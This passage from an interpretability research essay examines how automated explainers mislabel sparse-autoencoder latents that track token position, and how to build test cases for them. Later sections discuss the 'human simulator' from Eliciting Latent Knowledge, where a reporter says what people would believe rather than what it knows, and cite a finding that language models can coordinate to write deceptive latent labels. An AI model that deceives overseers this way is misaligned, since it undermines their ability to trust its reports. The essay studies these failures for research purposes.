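| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.831 → 0.733 | 0.780 → 0.599 | 0.779 → 0.581 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.800 → 0.760 | 0.789 → 0.751 | 0.679 → 0.623 | 0.684 → 0.629 |

Scores rose with random negatives for GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and all three Pythia models tested, whichever model wrote the explanations. For Pythia-1.4B, the 95% interval for the gain was 0.123 to 0.235 with Qwen as explainer and 0.030 to 0.117 with Mistral. Scores for the random latents changed by at most about 0.03 in any model.

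Each autoencoder contributed its own top 100 latents, so the figures before and after the removal are for different latents. In the affected models, the original ranking picked out unstable latents that reconstruct PC1, and the new ranking picked out others that were easier to explain. The removal therefore didn't make labels better in general.

The two explainer–scorer pairings give very different scores to the same latents. GPT-2's original top 100 latents scored 0.470 with one pairing and 0.665 with the other, a gap about as large as the effect of removing PC1 in several models. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models produced it. With hard negatives and Mistral as explainer, the gains from removing PC1 disappear for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B.

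Llama is an exception because its PC1 latents fire almost exclusively at the opening position, and its original top 100 scored very well. This is possibly because Llama's tokenizer puts a visible beginning-of-text marker there, and Delisle and Tan kept such markers in their data. An explainer shown the marker in every example can describe the latent correctly, and a scorer can then find the marker in new text. GPT-2's tokenizer adds no such marker by default, so the opening position holds an ordinary word. If the marker is the reason, much the same signal scores well only when a token in the text identifies it. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

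Hard negatives also lowered the average score of the random latents, by 0.04 to 0.16 in the original autoencoders. Hard negatives are a stricter test, but these might not show that the label "names" is wrong, because Delisle and Tan chose them by the similarity of latent directions. For the invented latent, the latents with the most similar directions may also track position, such as one that fires on tokens 21 to 40. Testing a topical label requires negatives that fit the label, which here means text that contains names.

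Delisle and Tan cite work by Chanin (2026), which found that several benchmark metrics for sparse autoencoders are noisy or fail to track whether an autoencoder has recovered known features. Those metrics assess whole dictionaries, but the finding is another reason not to rely on small differences between explanation scores.

### Dense latents and different kinds of signal

Detection has another problem with dense latents, because a snippet counts as active if the latent fires anywhere in it. If a latent fires independently on 10% of tokens, only 3% of 32-token snippets will contain no active token. At a density of 30%, about one in 90,000 will. Real latents often fire in runs, which leaves more snippets inactive, but those snippets may come from unusual text such as tables or code. The scorer could then succeed by recognizing tables, even if the label is wrong for ordinary prose. Scoring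 one target token at a time, as Delisle and Tan did, avoids this problem.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues come closest to breaking down scores by density. They studied 512 latents from a dictionary of about 131,000 for Qwen3.6-27B, 128 from each quarter of the density range. Labels written from 16 top examples had an average detection score of 0.810 overall and 0.774 in the rarest quarter. The rarest quarter's score dropped to 0.710 on a second set of test snippets, although that set covered fewer latents.

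We can learn little about dense latents from these figures. If about 100 latents were active at a typical token, at most 1,000 latents in the dictionary could be active on more than 10% of tokens. That would be about 3% of the densest quarter, or around four of the 128 sampled.

The researchers also broke down the 0.810 score. The scorer accepted 71% of the active snippets and correctly rejected 91% of the inactive ones. It accepted only 37% of snippets in the weakest quarter of each latent's activation range, so labels written from top examples often miss weak activity. Such a breakdown can expose a label that fits only strong examples, but whether it does depends on how the researcher divides the range. For the invented latent, activations of 10 and 10.5 both fall in the top quarter of the range from 0 to 10.5, so equal-width bands wouldn't separate openings with names from openings without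 them.

The study mainly examines a language model trained to write text that activates a given direction. The model receives only the direction, not an explanation, so its success rate is not an explanation score. But the rate indicates which signals are hard to recover from a direction. For the rarest quarter of latents, the best of eight texts activated the latent 62% of the time, compared with 97–98% for each of the other quarters.

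The failure rate also varied with the kind of signal. A labeler sorted a larger sample of about 2,000 latents by what their examples had in common, without knowing which had failed. The table gives the percentage of latents in each group that none of the eight texts activated.

| Kind of latent | Not activated |
|---|---|
| Template | 37.7% |
| Copy of earlier text | 34.4% |
| Numbers | 27.3% |
| List or table | 25.2% |
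| Particular word | 4.5% |
| Topic | 1.6% |

A separate classification found a 57% failure rate for 37 latents tied to whitespace position. The signal can often still be recovered from text. When another language model wrote new examples after reading 16 real snippets, it failed on only 3.4% of the list and table latents in the 512-latent set, compared with 29.2% for the model that had only the direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a single direction doesn't fully determine the contexts where such a latent fires. If so, any explainer that reads only directions should have trouble with formatting latents.

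Judges can also miss an obvious format. In another experiment, the researchers built a direction from texts containing structured lists, and their model wrote 64 texts from it. All 64 were lists, but the items were about politics. A judge asked to pick the matching concept from ten descriptions chose based on the lists' content instead of their form. A scorer that did the same would prefer a political label for a latent that responds to lists.

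### Agents that test their own explanations

SAGE, the agentic system of Han and colleagues, works well for signals visible in a short test sentence. For example, a latent in Qwen3-4B had the baseline label "English negative contractions", but SAGE's agents found that it fired on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". Another baseline label, about multithreading in computer code, was roughly right, but the tests showed that the latent does not fire on "lock" in its everyday sense.

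Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia-style labels, using GPT-5 for both. They tested ten latents in each of four layers in three models. SAGE scored higher on generation in every layer tested. The largest gain was in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, where its success rate was 0.67 and the baseline's was 0.12. Gains on simulation were smaller, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 for SAGE and 0.52 to 0.70 for the baseline.

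Generation resembles the test that SAGE uses while writing its explanations, so we should expect a large gain there. With only ten latents per layer, one latent can also change an average by up to 0.1.

The prompts instruct the agents to look for linguistic, semantic and structural patterns, but they never mention a token's position. When the reviewing agent asks for more tests, the sentences should be 3 to 10 words long. A control such as "Batteries last for hours" would activate the invented latent as strongly as almost any sentence with a name, so the agents would have good reason to reject "names". But every other short sentence would activate the latent too. The agents might conclude that it fires on all text, and nothing in the procedure would lead them to try the same sentence 200 tokens later. By contrast, a character-count latent with a range of 60 to 70 characters would not activate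 on that control sentence, which has only 25 characters.

SAGE is therefore better at showing that a topical label is wrong than at finding a position rule to replace it. A single instruction to repeat some tests after a long stretch of other text would probably make it better at finding position rules.

### Explainers that read the decoder direction

Two other systems dispense with example texts when they write an explanation. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, insert a latent's decoder direction into a language model's activations and train the model to put it into words. The training has three steps:

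1. The model learns to reproduce existing Neuronpedia labels.
2. It writes several candidate explanations for each new latent. Another language model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
3. The model learns to prefer a high-scoring candidate to a lower-scoring one. The researchers then repeat the second and third steps with the improved model.

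Using activation scores does help correct some bad labels. Latent 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written from this label, about buttons in a web page, produced an activation of 0. The new explanation named the programming language Dart and some of its standard components, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, higher than the previous recorded maximum of 80.6. The old label identified the right general subject but was far too broad. In the two Gemma 2 9B layers tested, the success rates on generation were 21% and 28% for the default labels, 39% and 49% for labels by GPT-5, and 46% and 55% for the new explanations. Part of the improvement over the default labels could therefore come from using a better explainer.

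The same reward could reinforce the false label on the invented latent. A text with a name at the beginning produces an activation of 10.5, and one without a name produces 10. The candidate "names" would therefore score slightly higher than the true rule whenever the texts for the true rule contained no names. But the system drops latents whose candidates have nearly equal scores, and it might well drop this one because the difference is less than 5%, in which case the explainer would learn nothing about position from it.

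Meng and colleagues also use only the decoder direction in SAEVerbalizer, but they train and test against the Neuronpedia labels that passed their screening. Their main measure is how often a judge finds that the new explanation agrees with the published one. In their best setup, which uses a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the explanations agreed for 52% of latents in a general test set and 56% in a more strictly screened one.

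Measuring agreement with a published label cannot reveal that the label is wrong. If Neuronpedia lists a position latent as "names", an explainer that outputs "names" is marked correct, while "first 20 tokens" is marked wrong. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that other researchers have found labels based on top examples to be too broad, wrong in meaning, unable to distinguish the latent's inputs from others, or missing any description of its effect on the output. Their screening could remove some of these labels, but "names" would pass it.

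A direction could in principle reveal position better than a snippet does, since it doesn't depend on which examples rank highest. But the explainer would have to learn the connection from correct position labels, and existing training labels include few of these if most position latents have topical labels. The failures of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' model on whitespace and list latents are another reason for doubt, although that model writes examples instead of explanations.

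### Who gets to see a token's position

The table lists what each method provides when it writes and tests an explanation.

| Method | Explainer's evidence | Test | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 32-token snippets with activation strengths | Scorer reads new snippets | Not given |
| Delisle and Tan | Target token and up to 32 tokens before it | Scorer reads new snippets of the same form | Indirect clue near the start |
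| SAGE | Top examples and short test sentences | New sentences, and simulation on held-out examples | Not given |
| SAEExplainer | Decoder direction | New text written from the explanation | Not given |
| SAEVerbalizer | Decoder direction | Judge compares the explanation with a published label | Not given |

None of these methods gives the explainer or the scorer a token's position. The length of Delisle and Tan's snippets is an accidental clue, because a snippet is shorter when fewer than 32 tokens precede the target. For example, if the target is the tenth token of the input, the snippet has only ten tokens. A scorer given the label "first 20 tokens" could use the snippet's length, but only with information about how the researchers cut the snippets.

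The simplest remedy is to print the token's index in the document next to each snippet. The true label for the invented latent would then score 1.00 in every version of the detection test. The false label would still score 0.75 against random negatives, so the scorer would also need snippets that contain names at positions where the latent doesn't fire. An explainer given the index could also wrongly label a latent by position when the position is incidental. For example, it could label a latent for dates of birth "start of the document" because the latent fires mostly in the first sentence of encyclopedia articles.

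## Building test cases for explainers and reading the results

Once researchers know which low-level signal a latent follows, they can use that latent to test explainers. Its top examples suggest a topic that the researchers know is wrong, and the test is whether the explainer finds the real rule. Failures are hard to interpret because the explainer may have lacked information or misread its instructions, and sometimes the researchers' own answer is wrong.

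### Choosing latents and writing the rule

Test latents should come from a search for a signal, such as position, rather than a search for bad labels. Suppose a search finds 50 stable position latents, 20 of which have topical labels on Neuronpedia. If a researcher keeps only those 20, the old explainer fails every case, so almost any new explainer will look like an improvement. With all 50, the old explainer's failure rate is 40%, which is a fair baseline. The stability checks come first because a latent that exists only by accident of the random seed has no correct label.

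The ground-truth rule should be precise enough for a short program to apply. "Fires near the start" is too vague, but "fires on a token if fewer than 20 tokens precede it in the document" is fine. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation as a claim that a neuron activates on all and only the text that fits a concept. This is a good standard for the rule too, and checking it requires both recall, the share of active tokens that the rule covers, and precision, the share of covered tokens that are active.

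The position rule has perfect recall and precision for the invented latent. If one token in 20 belongs to a name and documents are 1,024 tokens long, the explanation "part of a name" has 5% recall and 2% precision.

Real latents are messier, so the researcher should test whether the rule predicts activations better than the best available topical label. The researcher writes the rule using one set of documents. To choose the label, the researcher can have several explainers propose topical labels and keep the one that best predicts activations in the same set. The researcher then compares the rule and the label on held-out documents, which should include some from other collections. When estimating the uncertainty of the result, the researcher should resample whole documents instead of tokens, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

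The rule and the topic also need to be tested together. If position accounts for 80% of a latent's variance, the topic for 10% and the two together for 82%, the topic adds only 2 percentage points and the latent is a good test case. If each accounts for 40% and the two together for 80%, the latent is mixed, and an explanation that names only the topic is half right. Latent 4341, which responds to the beginnings of sentences but especially to topic sentences, may fall between these two cases.

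### A two-by-two set of texts

In ordinary text, a topic and a low-level signal usually occur together, so the researcher has to write texts that separate them. For the invented latent, each text contains a 15-token passage, with or without a name, either at the start or after 200 tokens of other text. For each of these four kinds of text, the table shows the highest activation each hypothesis predicts within the passage.

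| Hypothesis | Name, at start | No name, at start | Name, later | No name, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| First 20 tokens | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Names in the first 20 tokens | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names or the first 20 tokens | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Actual activation | 10.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The top examples all belong in the first column, where the four hypotheses make the same prediction. The predictions differ only in the two middle columns.

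Write $a_{pn}$ for the average activation in each kind of text, where $p$ is 1 for passages at the start and $n$ is 1 for passages with a name. The effects of position and of names are then

$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_{11}+a_{10}}{2} - \frac{a_{01}+a_{00}}{2}, \qquad \Delta_n = \frac{a_{11}+a_{01}}{2} - \frac{a_{10}+a_{00}}{2}$$

For the invented latent, position has an effect of 10.25 and names have an effect of 0.25. These two numbers don't always settle the matter. A latent that needs both a name and an early position has values of 10, 0, 0 and 0, so both effects are 5. They are also 5 for a latent that adds 5 for each condition separately, with values of 10, 5, 5 and 0. The interaction distinguishes them:

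$$I = (a_{11}-a_{10}) - (a_{01}-a_{00})$$

It is 10 for the latent that needs both conditions and 0 for the one that adds them.

Each passage should appear in both positions so that the wording stays constant. Each passage with a name should also have a second version that replaces the name with a description, such as "the chemist" for "Marie Curie". The researcher should write all the texts before running any explainer.

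Ma and colleagues built similar test cases for reasoning latents by inserting cue words into ordinary text and paraphrasing reasoning text. They used these texts to test claims about latents, not to grade explanations, which is their purpose in a test of explainers.

A scorer receives the explanation, a passage and the number of tokens before it, and predicts whether the latent is active in the passage. "First 20 tokens" gets a balanced accuracy of 100%. "Names" gets 50%, although it got 75% on random encyclopedia snippets. "Names near the start of a document" gets 75%, which seems about right for an explanation that includes the real signal but adds an unnecessary condition.

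### Topical latents as controls

An explainer that answers "position in the document" for every latent would get a perfect score on position latents. The test set therefore also needs latents that track topics, and each of these should give the opposite result on the same two-by-two test. A beekeeping latent, for example, should fire on beekeeping passages wherever they appear in a document and should not fire on other passages at the start.

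The controls should have about the same density as the low-level latents. Otherwise, an explainer could learn to write "position" whenever it sees many marked tokens. Matching is easy at a density of 2% but difficult at 30%, because ordinary topics don't cover that much text. None of the classes of dense latent that Sun and colleagues identified has a fixed topic.

One solution is to change the mix of documents. A beekeeping latent active on 1% of tokens in general web text might be active on 20% in a collection of mostly bee-related articles. The inactive snippets shown to the explainer should then come from the same collection, or it can't distinguish beekeeping from whatever else the articles share.

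Some controls should also be low-level latents whose signal is visible in a snippet, such as a latent that fires on the word "recipe". An explainer that labels this latent "cooking" has a general problem with low-level signals. If it labels such latents correctly but mislabels position latents, the more likely cause is that it lacks information about position.

### Varying the explainer's evidence

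Each explainer should label the same latents several times, with different evidence.

| Evidence | Possible reasons for a false topical label |
|---|---|
| Snippets only | The explainer had no access to positions |
| Snippets with each token's position | It overlooked or misread the positions, or took the question to be about topics |
| Whole documents with the active tokens marked | It missed a pattern that nobody had pointed out |
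| Results of inputs that it writes itself | It never tried the right input, or misread the results |

Printing token positions gives the explainer positional information but also strongly hints that position matters, while whole documents give the information without the hint. A 1,024-token document would contain 20 marked tokens at the start and then about 50 unmarked tokens that belong to names, which is direct evidence against the explanation "names". An explainer that succeeds with printed positions but fails with whole documents can use positional information, but doesn't do so without the hint.

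Longer prompts can also make explanations worse. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) got the best overall results from a prompt that gave plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. Adding highlights or activation values to that prompt made the results somewhat worse. A fair comparison should therefore include a version with shuffled position numbers, which is as long and cluttered as the version with real ones. If the explainer names position as the signal even when the numbers are shuffled, it is guessing from the layout of the prompt.

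*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on letting explainers run their own experiments. It is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions that language models have to describe. Some functions return a high value for words associated with a hidden concept, such as road transport. Others map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. Some models got a list of ten inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated. Others chose their own inputs, and others got the list and also chose their own. An evaluator then used each description to pick the function's real behaviour from three options, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The table gives the success rates.

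| Model and type of function | Own inputs | Given inputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hidden concept | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-4, relation | 78% | 74% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, hidden concept | 39% | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5, relation | 37% | 64% | 68% |

Without examples, the models tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function for spiders or *The New York Times*. These are old models, and current ones would probably do much better, but the result is a good reason to test agents both with and without examples.

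The examples in *FIND* came from lists that people had written to fit the hidden concept, so they were evidence for the right answer. The top examples of a mislabelled latent are misleading, and giving them to an agent could make its explanation worse. Comparing the agent's explanations with and without these examples would show whether this happens.

To compare two kinds of evidence, the researcher can count how many latents' labels change from wrong to right and how many change from right to wrong. Suppose printed positions correct 12 labels and make two correct ones wrong. If positions made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. This calculation treats the latents as independent, which they may not be.

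### Test beds with known answers

A researcher who invents a latent's activations already knows what it tracks. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used this approach for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They made OpenAI's neuron puzzles by hand, each an artificial activation pattern with a known answer, and a colleague solved them to provide a human baseline.

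Lee and colleagues later used all 19 puzzles to compare their prompts. They measured how similar each explanation was to the true answer by turning both into vectors and computing the cosine. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the average was 0.856 for OpenAI's original prompt and 0.866 for the best new one. They describe their prompts' advantage as on the edge of statistical significance because there are so few puzzles.

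The 0.866 is also hard to interpret because they report no score for deliberately wrong explanations. GPT-3.5's explanations of randomly chosen real neurons scored 0.82 to 0.85 for similarity to OpenAI's published explanations, many of which were probably poor. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee correct predictions. The vectors for "names at the start of a document" and "names in a document" might be very close, although only the first phrase mentions position.

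*FIND* has a larger set of problems and stricter tests. It includes 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters and 200 that respond to hidden concepts, including 60 that respond to either of two concepts. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The success rate depends heavily on the kind of test, though. On the string functions, GPT-4 succeeded 82% of the time when an evaluator matched its description to one of three examples, but only 23% of the time when its code had to reproduce the function's output exactly.

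A language model called Vicuna computes the outputs of the hidden-concept functions. It gave an average value of 0.85 to words that people had associated with the concept and 0.08 to unrelated words, so an agent testing these functions will sometimes get a misleading result.

Neither test bed consists of latents from a trained autoencoder. Sinii and Balagansky show tuning curves next to published labels for real character-count latents, but they do so to study the latents and don't score explainers.

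The two approaches can be combined. A program can give the invented latent an activation of 10 on each of the first 20 tokens of any real text, 0.5 extra on names and 0 elsewhere. The correct explanation is then certain, and an agent can test any number of inputs. The researcher can also vary the bonus for names from 0 to 5 to find out how strong the misleading signal must be before an explainer mentions names and leaves out position. Real latents are still necessary to show that these patterns occur in language models and that explainers get them wrong in practice.

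### The human simulator

A more ambitious use for these latents comes from a problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

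People train the reporter on cases they fully understand, where two very different reporters would do equally well. The direct translator puts into words what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the camera footage and the actions.

The two reporters give different answers when a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor has to represent the swap to predict the footage correctly. The direct translator therefore answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there, because a person watching the footage would think so.

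If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator can get a better training score than the direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes while the direct translator gives the true answer.

The invented latent parallels a mislabelled one. A person who reads its top examples would believe that it responds to names, and the explainer also labels it "names". This match could suggest that the explainer simulates a human reader.

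### Does a false topical label reveal a human simulator?

For this conclusion to hold, four things have to be true:

- People would give the same label if they saw the same evidence.
- The explainer had information that contradicts the label.
- The explainer used that information and so knew better, in whatever sense a language model can know something.
- It gave the label because people would believe it.

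The similarity to human labels is the easiest to check and probably holds in many cases. EleutherAI found that language models' explanations resemble people's. A proper test would have people label the same latents from the same snippets, as OpenAI did with its puzzles.

For most published labels, the explainer didn't have the information it needed. An explainer that sees 32-token snippets without their positions has no position information to report, so an honest explainer and a human simulator would write the same label. The invented latent's false label is then a reasonable guess from poor evidence. So, at least for position latents, the labels on Neuronpedia aren't evidence that explainers are human simulators.

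If the explainer is given positions or whole documents and still answers "names", the error suggests a bias toward topical explanations, although the instructions may also contribute. Paulo and colleagues ask the explainer what the marked text has in common, and "names" is a fair answer to that question. It would be better to ask for the rule that best predicts where the latent fires and to mention that the rule need not concern meaning.

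Even with a good prompt, a persistent error doesn't show that the explainer had identified the right answer. In one example from *FIND*, GPT-4 investigated a function that drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around an input of 6. It tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then wrote that the drop happens between −6 and 0. GPT-4 had all the information it needed but misread its results, and its answer wasn't one a person would have expected either.

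Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for a clear case of a model giving a bad answer despite knowing better: the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows the answer is wrong. Position latents fit the first two conditions well, because "start of the document" is easy to understand and the two-by-two texts clearly contradict the explanation "names". The third condition needs separate evidence. Christiano and colleagues say a model most likely knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event happened.

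To test an explainer for this directly, researchers can give it the marked documents and have it predict the latent's activations in the two-by-two texts without writing an explanation, then ask for an explanation in a separate run. If it predicts activity in early passages without names and none in later passages with names, but explains the latent as "names", then it can use the position rule but doesn't report it.

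An agent's records could provide similar evidence. Han and colleagues' agent, SAGE, starts with four candidate explanations for each latent, tests each one, and then accepts, rejects or revises it. A record of the agent accepting a position rule and then leaving it out of the final explanation would reveal much more than a false label alone.

That would still leave the reason for the answer open. The explainer might be working out what a person would believe, or it might prefer topics because most of the labels it has seen are topical. A human simulator's answers depend on what the reader can see, so the test should vary that while keeping the explainer's evidence fixed. For example, one prompt could specify that the reader sees only the snippets, and another that the reader also sees the positions. A human simulator should answer "names" to the first and "first 20 tokens" to the second,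 while an explainer with a fixed preference for topics should answer "names" to both. An unchanged answer would be good evidence against simulation, but a changed one wouldn't be conclusive, because an explainer may reasonably adapt to its audience.

In *DECODE*, which describes a system that helps researchers find faulty explanations, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels for latents. But a false topical label on a position latent is very weak evidence of deception, because an explainer can mislabel such a latent in many ordinary ways.

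The human simulator is a better comparison for explainers that learn from published labels and read only a latent's decoder direction, such as SAEVerbalizer. The direction may contain information about position, but training rewards the explainer for repeating any mistakes in the labels. Since language models wrote most of the labels, the explainer would learn to simulate another language model rather than a human. Nobody has yet shown that such an explainer can read position from a direction.

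### Objections to these test cases

The most serious objection is that "start of a document" is an ordinary human idea. The worry behind the human simulator is partly about systems that understand things people have no concepts for, and position latents can't test that. One example also suggests that explainers can name position when something in the text makes it visible. On Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, GPT-4o labels a latent in Gemma 2B "the beginning of a new text or document". The snippet lists car models, so GPT-4o could have chosen the topical label "cars", but it also contains the marker that opens a new document. The label may itself be wrong.

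This objection is correct, and it limits what the tests can show. But familiar ideas have the advantage of making wrong answers unambiguous. Christiano and colleagues also restrict themselves to simple questions with clear answers, and they consider training the reporter on cases similar to these tests, in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. This training would penalize a reporter that only repeats what an observer would believe.

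They also explain that this isn't enough, because the reporter could learn to simulate a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, and still fail on tricks no person understands. Similarly, an explainer trained on position latents might learn to answer like a person who has seen a plot of activation against position. That would make its labels more useful, but it wouldn't be evidence that the explainer can identify signals people wouldn't think to plot.

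Another objection is that dense latents are few and easy to filter out. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, roughly 105 of the 16,384 latents (0.6%) are dense. Someone who ignores every latent with a density above 10% loses very little of the dictionary.

However, such a filter misses low-level latents that aren't dense, including most of the latents for first letters in that layer. Latent 357, for example, is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and of the 100 tokens it affects most, 91 start with the same letter. Sinii and Balagansky mention latents that fire only within a narrow range, such as 5 to 10 characters after a line break. If lines are 150 characters long, that range covers about 4% of the text. The invented latent would also pass the filter in long documents.

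The small number of latents is a bigger problem for the statistics. Neighbouring layers share much of their dense subspace, so five position latents from five layers may all reflect one signal. The effective number of test cases could therefore be far smaller than the number of latents, and researchers should group related latents before calculating uncertainty.

The ground-truth rule can also be a proxy for something else, as the newline rule was for latent 8680. Grading explanations by how well they predict the latent's activations on held-out text reduces the harm. An explanation that predicts them better than the researcher's rule does should get full marks, and the researcher should correct the rule.

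Finally, developers could tailor explainers to pass these tests. Adding "consider the token's position" to a prompt might get most of these cases right. That would help people who need accurate labels, but the score would be much weaker evidence of how the explainer handles signals that nobody has prepared it for. Researchers can guard against this by keeping one type of signal secret. For example, they could let developers practise on position latents and then test on character-count or word-class latents. They can also train new dictionaries with different seeds, so that an explainer can't rely on published information about particular latents.

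Test cases are still needed when several explainers agree, because the explainers may have the same biases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this in *DECODE*, which compares explanations from three explainers, so they also include three kinds of score and human judgement. People use the explanations and scores to sort latents into categories such as "Well-Explained" and "Missed Syntax". The latter is for explanations that omit a surface pattern, such as part of a word that all the examples share.

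All these safeguards could fail together on the invented latent. Three explainers would write "names", a person who read the examples would agree, and the detection score would be decent. Researchers can therefore use latents with known rules to measure how often agreement is misleading, which is hard to estimate when a latent's real function is unknown.

### Harder cases with less certain answers

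Context-binding latents would make harder test cases, because no fixed topic describes them. It is easy to show that a specific label is wrong, but much harder to decide which explanation deserves full marks. If these latents are registers, the right explanation is something like "one of the main ideas of the current text", but this doesn't predict which tokens in a new text will activate them.

One way to test this answer is to mark the active tokens in the first half of a text and have the scorer predict which tokens are active in the second half. If the latent keeps the same role within a text, the scorer should do well with these marks and badly with marks from a different text. However, a latent for a general property that is hard to name could produce the same result, so an explanation can score well by describing the pattern without establishing what the latent represents.

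The correct answer for an entropy latent is more exact, because a program can calculate the model's uncertainty at every token. "How unsure the model is about the next word" is easy to say, but few people would think of it while reading snippets. Entropy latents therefore come closer than position latents to tracking a signal that human readers would miss.

The snippets for an entropy latent don't include the model's probabilities. But the explainer is also a language model, and its own uncertainty about the next word probably resembles that of the model under study. It may therefore already have a rough estimate of the entropy, even if it can't use this to write an explanation. Running the test with and without the entropy values would help show whether it can.

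The main drawback is that there are few good cases. Latents 13748 and 14325 count as a single case because they are a pair, and some of the other candidates had almost no effect on entropy.

Uncertain answers distort the results in a predictable way. Suppose 20% of the answers in a test are wrong, and an explainer finds the true rule for 90% of the latents. If it never happens to match a wrong answer, its measured success rate is

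$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

The apparent error rate is 28%, almost three times the real 10%, and a researcher could easily mistake the difference for a bias toward topical explanations. Comparisons between kinds of evidence are less distorted. If printing positions raises the real success rate from 30% to 90%, the measured rate still rises from 24% to 72%. Context-binding and entropy latents are therefore more useful for comparing explainers or kinds of evidence than for estimating how often an explainer is wrong, and their results should stay separate from those for position latents.
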